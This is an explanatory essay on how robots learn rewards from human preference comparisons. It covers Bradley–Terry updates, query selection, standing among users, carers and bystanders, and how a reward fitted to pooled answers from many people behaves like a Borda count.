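# Whose preferences a robot learns, and who decides: reward learning with diverse users and environments

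## How a robot learns a reward from a person's answers

Preference-based reward learning gives a robot a goal without anyone having to write that goal down. The robot shows a person two or more behaviours, the person picks the best one, and an algorithm infers a rule that would explain the person's choices. Researchers use this method for tasks where people can easily recognise good behaviour but struggle to specify it, such as deciding how much room a car should leave when it changes lanes or how a robot arm should carry a full mug past a laptop.

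A robot that delivers lunches and parcels in an office building can move quickly down a corridor and pass close to people, or it can slow down and give them more room. Someone waiting for lunch may want it to be quick, while someone who walks with a stick may want it to keep its distance. Engineering alone can't settle the balance, because it depends on what people want. The mathematics starts with one person, and the difficulty with two is easier to see once that simpler case is clear.

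### Rewards, features and weights

A reward function is a rule that gives each robot behaviour a number, which the robot then tries to make as high as possible. The behaviour in question is a trajectory, one complete course from start to finish: here, the whole trip from the front desk to the third floor. A trajectory is a long record of positions and speeds, so designers reduce it to a few features, which are measured properties such as average speed or distance kept from people. Each feature gets a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the reward is the sum of features times weights:

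R(trajectory) = w · φ = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on clearance × clearance)

The designers choose the features before anyone answers anything, which leaves the robot only the weights to learn.

Suppose both features run from 0 to 1. Trajectory A is faster, with speed 0.9 and clearance 0.2, and trajectory B keeps more distance, with speed 0.4 and clearance 0.8. For simplicity, suppose the only possible sets of weights are w1 = (2, 1), for a person who cares more about speed, and w2 = (1, 2), for a person who cares more about clearance. The robot starts by giving each set a probability of one half.

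### What one answer is worth

The robot now puts a query to the person: A or B? A perfectly consistent person would always pick the trajectory with the higher reward, and a single answer would rule out one of the two hypotheses. Real people misjudge, get distracted and hesitate between close options. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person picks the better of two options more often the larger the difference in reward:

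P(person picks B) = exp(β · R(B)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))]

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how consistently a person's answers follow the reward attributed to that person. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person picks the higher-reward option nearly every time.

With β = 1, the example comes out like this:

| Hypothesis | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of the answer "B" | Probability before | Probability after "B" |
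|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.401 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| w2 = (1, 2) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.668 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by the chance of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For w2 that is 0.5 × 0.668 divided by (0.5 × 0.668 + 0.5 × 0.401), or 0.625. The robot now leans slightly towards clearance. It repeats the calculation after each new answer, starting from the latest probabilities.

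How far it leans depends heavily on β. Had the designers set β to 5, the same single answer would have taken w2 to 0.89. Answers alone cannot fix both β and the size of the weights, since β multiplies the reward: a person with weights (2, 1) and β = 1 produces exactly the same pattern of answers as one with weights (1, 0.5) and β = 2. The data do not distinguish someone who cares a great deal from someone who answers carefully. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, deal with the loose scale by capping the length of the weight vector at 1, on the ground that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference. (The example skips the cap for the sake of round numbers.)

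A working system considers a continuum of weights instead of two candidates. Bıyık and Sadigh approximated this continuum with 1,000 weight vectors sampled from the current distribution. The update also assumes that, given the weights, each answer is independent of the earlier ones, so it treats a person who changes their mind halfway through as someone with fixed preferences who gives noisy answers.

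### Choosing the next query

An answer to a two-way query carries at most one bit of information, and few people will answer hundreds of queries, so it matters a lot which ones the robot picks. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern robotic form of choosing queries based on earlier answers. Its algorithm used the answers so far to generate each new pair of trajectories, and in an autonomous driving task it reached the right reward faster than methods that did not.

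Their criterion for choosing queries was volume removal. The robot tracks how probable each possible set of weights is. Each answer removes probability from the weights that made that answer unlikely, and the robot picks the query it expects to remove the most. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so the robot plans only one query ahead.

Volume removal favours queries whose possible answers look equally likely in advance. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a query showing the same trajectory twice is optimal by this measure. A query's score is the volume it removes on average, which equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. Before any answer arrives, the office robot gives "B" a probability of about 0.535, so the query A-or-B scores 0.498.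 If the robot shows A twice, each answer has a probability of exactly one half, and the query scores higher, at 0.500, even though the robot would learn nothing from the answer.

In practice the failure is usually milder, and the robot asks about two trajectories so similar that no person could rank them with any confidence. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has to learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, and asks whether the passenger would prefer 24.9 or 25.1.

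Their remedy was to score queries by information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. It can be rearranged into a form that explains why it helps:

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights)

A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. Showing A twice now scores zero, because all the uncertainty about the answer comes from the person. Comparing A with B scores about 0.05 bits, and a starker pair, the fastest trip with no clearance against the slowest with the most clearance, scores about 0.16. Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a task with a physical robot arm, mixing 15 questions from each method in each task. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier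 on all three tasks. The same framework gives a stopping rule, in which each question carries a penalty and the robot stops asking when no remaining question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty.

### Practice in 2026

Recent work still uses information gain but focuses on asking better questions. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery robot that trades path length against terrain. On a fixed street map, two sets of weights may recommend the same route, and then no query on that map can distinguish them. Their software therefore changes the surface of some streets on the map until the two sets recommend different routes. With six queries per task and 25 participants, the learned rewards for the navigation task had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two older methods.

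In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a simulated arm carry a cup of coffee near a person and a laptop. Their robot starts from demonstrations and works out which features the demonstrator neglected. It then directs its queries at those features and tells the person which one to watch. In a study with 12 participants and ten queries per task, the targeted queries and these explanations each brought the learned reward closer to the intended one. But one participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

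In both studies, "intended" means what the researchers told participants to want, which was to keep the mug upright and away from the laptop, or to avoid crossing asphalt. The researchers needed a known target to measure how close the learned weights came to it. The studies are therefore good evidence that a robot can recover an aim from a handful of answers, but much weaker evidence about what people want from a robot when nobody assigns them an aim. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outliers in their tabletop task may have come from participants who did not follow the instructions. Some of those participants could have been answering according to their own preferences.

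### Why ask, when a person could demonstrate

A person can also teach a robot by demonstrating a task, such as by steering a robot arm or driving a car, and an algorithm infers the reward from the demonstration. One demonstration provides far more information than one comparison, and the two combine well. Bıyık and colleagues proved that when the robot chooses queries by information gain, collecting demonstrations before asking queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

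Demonstrations are hard to give, though. Fifteen people trained a physical robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration plus 15 queries, and judged that the arm did the task better when trained with queries. In several cases, the reward learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm never reached for its goal. The participants did not find the queries easier overall, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one. Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who answered queries, with an earlier group who had guided a robot arm by hand. Answering queries was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire), but total workload did not differ significantly.

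Another objection to demonstrations is that people may not want what they demonstrate. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this in a driving simulator with 15 students. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own. They also tried to disguise it by changing the scenery and smoothing out jitter in the steering, because people in the pilot runs had recognised their own clumsy braking. The participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it seemed to their own driving.

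Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, but this is weak evidence because they had four styles to choose from on each task. The stronger result is that, on average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, between 80 and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67% misidentified which style that was. One passenger, in a car that was replaying their own lane change, said it left more room "than I would have probably".

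The study was small, its participants were mostly under 25, and the simulator gave no sense of motion, which may have dulled their sense of speed. It also offered only four driving styles, so it found the best of those four, not the style each person would have chosen freely. Queries have the same limit, because a person can only prefer something the robot has shown. Still, the finding is a serious problem for a designer who planned to copy the user's driving and treat the result as the user's preference. It is a reason to ask people how they want to be driven, and to ask more than once. The gap between people's own style and their preferred style varied significantly with the driving task, so a preference for caution in one manoeuvre did not reliably carry over to another.

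### One reward behind the answers

All these methods learn a single set of weights, w. Every answer updates the same distribution over weights, and the update doesn't record who gave the answer. Bıyık and Sadigh mention that when nobody needs a personalised result, designers can send a batch of queries to a population in parallel. The algorithm runs the same way, regardless of what its output then represents. Zhou and Biyik (2026) extend the approach from weighted features to neural networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They say they designed their method mainly for one annotator, and when they tried labels from a crowd, none of the five methods they compared fitted the answers well.

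For the office robot, this means that the formulas treat the person waiting for lunch and the person with the stick as one teacher, someone whose answers train the reward, with one set of weights and some noise. The formulas have no term for disagreement and assume that one reward lies behind all the answers.

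## Who has a claim to be counted

A reward-learning algorithm cannot determine from people's answers whose answers it should learn from. The company that runs the office robot must therefore choose whom to ask before the first query. It could ask the staff who order lunch, everyone who walks the corridors, or paid strangers who have never entered the building. The robot would probably learn different weights from each group.

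Standing is a person's claim to have their preferences count in what the robot does. The term comes from law, where it means the right to bring a case to court. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) applies it to machines that take their values from a group of people. The designers of these machines have to decide who has standing, how to measure what those people value, and how to combine the results. Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the machine, because any procedure for working out who counts must start from the views of some people and not others. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to grant it.

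Baum's main example is an autonomous car that learns how to drive from its occupants. Driving fast saves them time, but driving slowly saves energy and causes less pollution for everyone else. Baum cites an estimate that energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on the car's programming. The car could learn its occupants' preferences perfectly and still give weight to people outside only if the occupants happened to care about them.

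### The people behind "the human"

Where robots work, different people answer the queries, live with the robot and bear the consequences, though research on reward learning often refers to "the human" as if one person did all three. A user is a person the robot serves directly. The teacher answers the queries and may never live or work with the robot. A bystander is someone the robot affects who doesn't use it and whom nobody consulted. The deployer is the company or institution that puts the robot into service and is responsible for it. The owner may be any of these parties or someone else. In care work there are often two users, the person receiving care and the carer.

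Here is one plausible way the roles could fall in three settings:

| Role | Exercise robot in a nursing home | Delivery robot on a pavement | Household robot when a child visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Leasing firm | Delivery company | Host |
| User | Resident and carer | Customer | Host |
| Teacher | Staff at another home | Paid raters watching videos | Host and the maker's testers |
| Bystander | Room-mate | Pedestrians | Child |
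| Deployer | Nursing home | Delivery company | Maker |

A robot's behaviour can affect people who had no part in teaching it. A resident does exercises with a robot, but staff who have never met her taught it how hard to push. A delivery customer is indoors and sees only the last few metres of the robot's trip, while a man with a pram, who ordered nothing, has to get past it halfway down the street. A host has taught a household robot to move briskly through empty rooms, but a four-year-old is now in one of those rooms.

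Children are a hard case for Baum as well. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and excluding them is arguably unfair, but Baum thinks it may do little damage as long as their parents have standing, since parents look out for them. That reassurance doesn't apply to the visiting child, whose parents taught this robot nothing.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes four parties (the AI agent, the user, the developer and society) to describe how an assistant can favour one at another's expense. This improves on treating "the human" as a single party and may be detailed enough for software on a screen, but it is too coarse for robots. "User" covers a carer and a patient who disagree, and "society" covers both a pedestrian half a metre from the robot's wheels and a taxpayer at the other end of the country.

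Field studies show some of what bystanders put up with. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of two cleaning-robot systems at a large European airport. The users were the cleaners who started the machines and worked beside them, and the bystanders were travellers there to catch planes. The robots were technically proficient, but they disrupted the flow of people because they could not follow how walkers adjust to one another, who is walking with whom, or what a particular spot is for. When a robot stops suddenly, people nearby may stop too, unsure whether to go or wait.

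Brown and colleagues review studies of commercial delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea, and note that passers-by regularly do "accommodation work", such as clearing a path or changing their own route. In Tallinn, people freed delivery robots stuck in snow. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) relays the ethical worry that these people were working for a delivery company without pay. Stepping aside is also harder for some people than for others, and *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) mentions accessibility concerns, especially for people with disabilities.

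A company could try to learn from the bystanders who engage with its robot, but they don't represent everyone who encounters it. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes 15.5 hours of observing a robot in public places, during which passers-by stepped in 29 times to help it resolve an uncertainty. The study also included interviews with 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had paused or looked at it and then left. Both groups had shown some interest in the robot, so neither would include someone who saw it from a distance and took another route.

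### What could give someone a claim

Disagreement gets sharper when the people involved know each other. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) mentions a carer who wants a patient to exercise more, which the patient resists. Suppose the patient is 80 and recovering from a fall, and a robot leads her through leg exercises. Her carer, a trained physiotherapist, wants her to do 20 minutes a day, but she wants to stop after 10. Her daughter pays for the robot, and the nursing home is responsible for her safety.

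All four could claim a say. Each claim depends on a fact about the person and a moral principle that makes that fact a reason to give them a say, and people can dispute either one.

The patient can point out that the exercises happen to her. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, she has a claim to be counted. Baum calls this the procedural justification and links it to the slogan "no taxation without representation". But the principle has no natural boundary. The exercises also affect the other residents waiting for their turn and the room-mate who has to listen to the counting. The pollution from Baum's car reaches people not yet born, so nobody could ask everyone affected.

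One reply is that claims differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, the room-mate has a claim to some quiet, but it is much weaker than the patient's claim over her own legs. Some claims can also be met without a query. For example, a limit on noise after nine in the evening serves the room-mate whether or not anyone asked her. The drawback is that someone must judge how strong each claim is.

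The daughter argues that she pays for the robot, and people may decide how to use what they pay for. But paying for a machine gives her no authority over the people it handles. If it did, she could gain a say over her mother's body by buying her a robot. Her argument is stronger for choices that affect nobody else, such as which cupboard the plates go in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about AI in general, that where a system does little harm to others, little is lost if each party runs its own system for its own goals. A machine with wheels and arms, in rooms that other people use, allows fewer such choices than a chatbot does.

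The carer has expertise. She knows what 20 minutes a day does for a patient's chances of walking unaided, and a robot should act on the best available knowledge. But the dispute is partly about how much that outcome is worth, and no physiotherapy course covers how much discomfort this particular woman should accept to reach the garden by spring. The carer could answer that she has treated many patients who gave up early and regretted it. That is relevant evidence about the patient's life, but the patient has evidence too. Civit credits carers with expertise in the task and care recipients with direct experience of the interaction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people a harm hits hardest also tend to know more about its effects. Both women therefore have a claim to be heard because of what they know, but that knowledge doesn't entitle either of them to make the final decision.

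Vulnerability is another ground for a claim to be counted. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from three features of the relationship between the developer of an AI assistant and its user. The developer has continuing control over things central to the user's welfare, the user cannot protect herself against the developer's choices, and over time she comes to rely on the developer. These features do not by themselves make the developer a trustee, since an employer has similar control over an employee without being one. Lange argues that the relationship becomes one of trust because the developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest, if only by designing a system that presents itself as being on her side. The developer then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

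Lange writes about software assistants, but an exercise robot in a nursing home also fits Lange's description well. The duties fall on whoever has control, so a home that sets the exercise programme would share them with the manufacturer. The description fits pedestrians poorly, because a delivery company's choices affect them but the company never undertook to act on their behalf.

People who cannot get away from a robot lack the ordinary way of making their preferences felt, and asking them what they want makes up for some of that. An annoyed customer can switch to another delivery company, and a fit pedestrian can step off the kerb, but a woman who needs help to stand up or a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement has no such option. This is a reason to give them a say, even if one could object that vulnerability alone justifies only protection, as when parents protect toddlers by overruling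 them.

Finally, the nursing home can argue that it will be legally responsible if a resident falls, and that nobody should be held responsible for what they cannot control. But this responsibility also gives the home an interest in avoiding blame, and a robot that served that interest might keep residents in their chairs all day. The home's argument therefore supports a veto over dangerous behaviour much better than it supports a vote on everything else.

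Responsibility also creates duties to the people affected. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends that researchers focus less on involving people in training AI and more on holding AI accountable to the people its decisions affect. It offers public health officials and car designers as examples to follow. They don't poll everyone, but people typically have good reason to accept their decisions, because they work under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that others can contest. A pedestrian may benefit more from an explanation and a working complaints line than from being asked about their preferences.

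These arguments support giving the patient a vote, the carer a hearing, and the home a veto. An algorithm that pools all their answers in one dataset gives them the same kind of influence, because each only adds a few more comparisons.

### Why the patient says no

Suppose the robot offers the patient a choice between a 10-minute session and a 20-minute one, and she picks the shorter. Perhaps the longer session hurts in a way that her carer hasn't noticed. Perhaps she is tired this afternoon, although she agreed to the programme on Monday and will be glad of it in a month. She may understand that 20 minutes would help her walk further, but care more about a quiet afternoon. Or she may have dementia and no longer know what the exercises are for.

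The Bradley–Terry model treats these cases alike, although they have little in common morally. In each, she picked the shorter session, so its reward is probably higher. If the exercise hurts, her answer is medical information that the carer has her own reasons to want. If she is tired, the conflict is partly between what she wanted on Monday and what she wants today, and the carer is defending Monday's preference. If she has weighed it up and prefers the quiet afternoon, the carer's expertise no longer applies. If she no longer understands the choice, someone has to speak for her, and Baum points out that the designers then face the original questions again: who should be the proxy, and how should they measure the proxy's view?

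So the case is more than a conflict between two preferences, and settling it requires knowing which of these situations applies. Somebody has to ask her the reason for her preference, because more comparisons between short and long sessions won't help much.

*Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts* (Civit, Stower and colleagues, 2024) discusses a milder case. A nutritionist has told a home robot that its user should consume less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. If the robot follows the nutritionist, the user may lose trust in it and fetch the soda himself. If it follows the user, his health may suffer. One of the paper's suggestions is to interpret the request as a wish for something to drink, and offer water. That may well work, but it replaces what the user asked for with something his nutritionist would approve of, and whether this counts as help depends on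 what the robot owes him.

### Preference, good and norm

There are at least three candidates. A person's preference is what they would choose. Their good is what makes their life go better, whether or not they would choose it. A norm is a shared standard for how someone in a given role should behave, such as the rule that carers stop when a patient tells them to. The 80-year-old may prefer 10 minutes and benefit from 20, while the norm gives her the final decision.

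Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes more finely between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The patient's instruction is "stop". Her intention may be to avoid pain, her revealed preference is what her past choices suggest she wants, and her ideal preference is what she would want if she were well informed and had thought it through. A robot that faithfully served one of these could fail to serve the others.

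People's preferences can also diverge over time from what is good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A resident who has not been outside for two years may have stopped wanting to go, and a robot that learned from her answers would learn to leave her indoors.

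Which of the three an answer reveals depends on the question. "Which session would you rather do?" asks for a preference, "Which would do you more good?" asks for a judgement about welfare, and "Which should the robot give to someone in your condition?" asks about a norm. All three questions produce a choice between two options, and the algorithm from the previous section will fit weights to the answers to any of them, or to a mixture.

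Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers often misdescribe what they collect. When companies train language models on human comparisons, they ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, so the raters are judging how well a response meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the same of an early robotics study that asked people how well a robot achieved its goal. The studies by Tung and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues also fit this description, because both assigned the aims.

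A stated standard still leaves room for the teacher's own priorities. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two datasets of comparisons between language-model responses and concludes that annotators have wide, unexamined latitude in ranking conflicting principles. Similarly, two carers in the nursing home could each pick the session they sincerely consider "appropriate" and disagree, because one puts recovery first and the other puts comfort first. The robot would treat both answers as information about appropriateness.

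Watching what people do instead of asking them can give a different answer. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and a designer could defend either as reflecting her true view. Basu and colleagues found a related gap in their simulator, where people preferred a more cautious style than their own. The designer therefore has to choose which measure to use. Baum notes that a designer could choose the one that gives the better result, but the designer would then be judging which result is better, a decision they had hoped to leave to other people.

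### Preferences, principles or roles

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what should replace that judgement. The best-known preference-based account is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He uses "preferences" broadly, to cover everything a person cares about.

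In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), including Russell, extend this approach to several people. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise some combination of them. They accept that no robot can perfectly match everyone's preferences when those preferences differ. Their model contains N people but doesn't determine who they are, so someone has to decide who counts before the calculation begins.

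The exercise case shows a second gap. If preferences cover everything people care about, the carer's wish for 20 minutes counts in the same sum as the patient's wish for 10. If a daughter sided with the carer, the two of them could outweigh the patient on the patient's own exercise. If only preferences about one's own life count, the carer's wish adds almost nothing to the sum but is still information about what is good for the patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the first kind all-things-considered preferences and the second kind welfare preferences, and they warn that the preferences researchers actually elicit may match neither. Counting only welfare preferences seems much closer to what most people would want from a nursing home, but it is a moral choice that collecting people's preferences cannot settle.

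Baum takes this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Designers may turn to society's views because they don't want to impose their own, or because they would rather not think about ethics at all. Using society's views achieves neither aim, because society has no single view to find. Designers get different results depending on whose views they count, how they measure them and how they combine them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) likewise conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often in ways that are hard to see.

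For the first Baum, this strengthens the case for building in a fixed ethical view instead. The worry, which Baum acknowledges, is that a fixed view gives standing only to whoever chooses it. For a commercial robot, that would be the company. Asking people at least gives them a chance to object.

Gabriel tries to avoid both the sum and the fixed view. He argues that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, theorists should look for fair principles rather than true ones, meaning principles people could endorse on reflection despite their differences. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?*. They reject the proposals that AI should follow human intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because these give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and partly because they ignore the need to justify an AI system to the people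 its actions influence. They argue that AI should instead follow whatever principles come out of a fair process. On this view, the pedestrian counts from the start. The delivery company owes her a justification because its robot is in her way, even though she isn't a customer.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of what such a process might produce, from five studies with 2,508 participants. Some participants chose a principle for an AI system from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in the group they would occupy. They chose principles that favour the worst-off more often than people who knew their position did, and the difference came from greater concern for fairness, not from politics or attitudes to risk. For a robot on a pavement, this would mean choosing its rules before learning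 whether you will be the customer, a jogger or a man with a white cane. The experiments show that the procedure changes what people choose, but they cannot test the philosophical claim that a robot should follow the changed choice.

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case, which is a problem for any account of this kind. In data on language-model responses, the principles conflict or favour neither option in a substantial share of comparisons. Gabriel and Keeling expect a fair process to yield a complete set of context-sensitive principles, which looks optimistic for robots. Even if everyone agreed that delivery robots should give way to people who have trouble walking, that principle would not specify how far a robot should back up, for how long, or what it should do when backing up would block a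 doorway. Queries could settle such details, but someone would have to choose whom to ask, which raises the question of standing again at this more detailed level.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, and that the people with a stake in it should negotiate those norms. The system still learns each user's preferences, but its role determines what it does with them. A good assistant, in their description, respects the person's autonomy, helps them make an informed choice and takes account of other people's values. An exercise robot built on this model might explain what the extra 10 minutes would achieve, encourage the patient to try, and stop when she says so. The carer would have a say in the design of the programme but not in every session.

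This fits the exercise case better than a sum of preferences does, mainly because people already have a fairly detailed idea of what good carers do. It helps less where a role is new, since nobody grew up with norms for pavement robots. Established norms can also be bad, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise. They think norms are easier to agree on than a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences, but they also consider what happens if people fail to agree. In that case, designers could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or the parties could run separate systems where these impose little on others. Separate systems would not help on a pavement, because two companies' robots with different manners would still meet the same pedestrians. With hypothetical agreement, someone has to say what people would agree to, and for pavement robots that will often be the deployer.

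Actual negotiation is slower, but people have tried it on a small scale. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* describes interviews with people with mobility disabilities, then interviews with robot builders that drew on the first set, and finally workshops with both groups. Most of the participants with disabilities will encounter these robots as bystanders, so a company that queried only its customers would never have heard from them.

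## What one reward fitted to everyone's answers represents

Suppose the company behind the office robot has chosen whom to ask, and each of those people has answered some queries. The simplest next step is to combine all the answers into one dataset and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to them, as if one person had given them all. This pooled reward ranks trajectories just as a reward learned from one person does, but it may not describe the preferences of anyone in the building. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person with these preferences a "mythical user".

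Most of the mathematics of pooled rewards comes from research on language models, where the options are chatbot responses. A robot's options are trajectories, and each result applies to them only if its assumptions still hold.

### Fast or slow

Say the robot can take the corridor fast or slow, and that a number from 0 to 1 measures how well each option suits each person. Of the people in the building, 80% give fast 1 and slow 0.8. They would like their lunch soon but don't mind waiting. The other 20% give fast 0 and slow 1, because a fast robot frightens them or forces them against the wall. The averages are:

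- fast: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- slow: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84

So slow has the higher average utility. (Whether average utility is the right target, and whether one scale can fit everyone, are separate questions.) Now the robot asks a great many people "fast or slow?", once each, and pools the answers. With only two options, the pooled reward favours whichever wins more than half of the comparisons. That depends on the rationality coefficient β:

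| How people answer | The 80% pick fast | The 20% pick fast | Fast wins overall | Pooled reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 55.0% | 26.9% | 49.4% | slow |
| β = 10 | 88.1% | under 0.01% | 70.5% | fast |
| no noise | 100% | 0% | 80% | fast |

The reason is the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing one option. Near the middle the curve is almost straight, so someone who cares five times as much leans almost five times as far from 50%. With β = 1, the majority lean 5.0 points towards fast and the minority 23.1 points towards slow. Weighted by group size, these leans become 4.0 and 4.6 points, so slow narrowly wins. Further out the curve flattens, because a probability can't exceed 100%. With β = 10, the leans are 38.1 and 50.0 points, or 30.5 and 10.0 after weighting. Fast now wins because the minority, who still care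 five times as much, lean only about 1.3 times as far.

The robot's choice changes at a β of about 1.8, so a designer who trained people to answer more carefully would move it away from the option with the higher average utility. The robot can infer how strongly people feel only from inconsistencies in their answers, so it cannot learn this from perfectly consistent answers.

### A voting rule inside the fit

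With more than two options, the pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to many people's answers puts the options in exactly this order.

The proof is short. Take the reward that fits the answers best. If it predicted that slow wins less often than slow really does, raising slow's reward a little would improve the fit, so it was not the best fit after all. At the best fit, then, every option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one:

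observed average win rate of a = average over all options b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the fitted reward, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and an option compared with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side increases with r(a), so an option with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward. In a pooled dataset, the most important hidden context is who answered. Other examples are the day of the week, the criterion a rater had in mind, and the mistakes a rater makes when tired.

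Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A chatbot trained on a pooled reward learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, when people answer without noise, an option's Borda count is the average, over people, of the option's percentile in each person's own ranking. A person who finds a trajectory terrifying and a person who merely finds it the least convenient both rank it last, so both lower its score by the same amount. This hides the fear of the person with the stick, but it also stops anyone from dominating the result by having extreme preferences.

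The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs of options drawn at random, and a separate score for every option. Robots usually violate the last assumption, because their reward is a weighted sum of a few features and changing one weight changes the score of every trajectory at once. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward can fail even unanimity, ranking one option above another when everybody prefers the other. This can happen because the same few weights have to account for all the comparisons. The best fit matches comparisons that are numerous or involve large differences in features, and it may get a unanimous preference wrong if that preference rests on a small difference. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. With only two or three features, pooling may therefore not match Borda count, which is best read as what pooling tends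 towards when the features are rich enough.

### When the pooled reward matches the average

The pooled reward can rank options in the same order as average utility even when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens if people's departures from the average look like the same random noise for every option. A departure is a person's utility for an option minus the average utility for that option. If these departures are independent across options and follow the same distribution, and the difference between two of them can be arbitrarily close to zero, the option with the higher average utility wins more comparisons.

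The corridor example does not meet this condition. For fast, the remainders are +0.2 for the majority and −0.8 for the minority. For slow, they are −0.04 and +0.16. The distributions differ, and they aren't independent, since the people far below the average on fast are also the ones above it on slow. This is likely wherever a particular behaviour is hard on people with a particular kind of body. The condition fits better where people differ for unrelated reasons, as they might over which of several similar routes the robot takes to the third floor.

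Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled reward can misrank options even when, for every pair, most answers favour the option with the higher average utility. This reward ranks options by Borda count, which depends on how often each option is chosen over all the others, so a third option can reverse the order of two that the majority ranks correctly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover average utility from the same answers in every case, however many comparisons it gets. The argument uses two populations that give identical answers but have different averages. With β = 10, fast wins 70.5% of comparisons in the office. It would also win 70.5% in a second building where everyone had the same mild preference for fast, by 0.087. Average utility favours slow in the office and fast in the second building, but an algorithm that receives only anonymous answers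 must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

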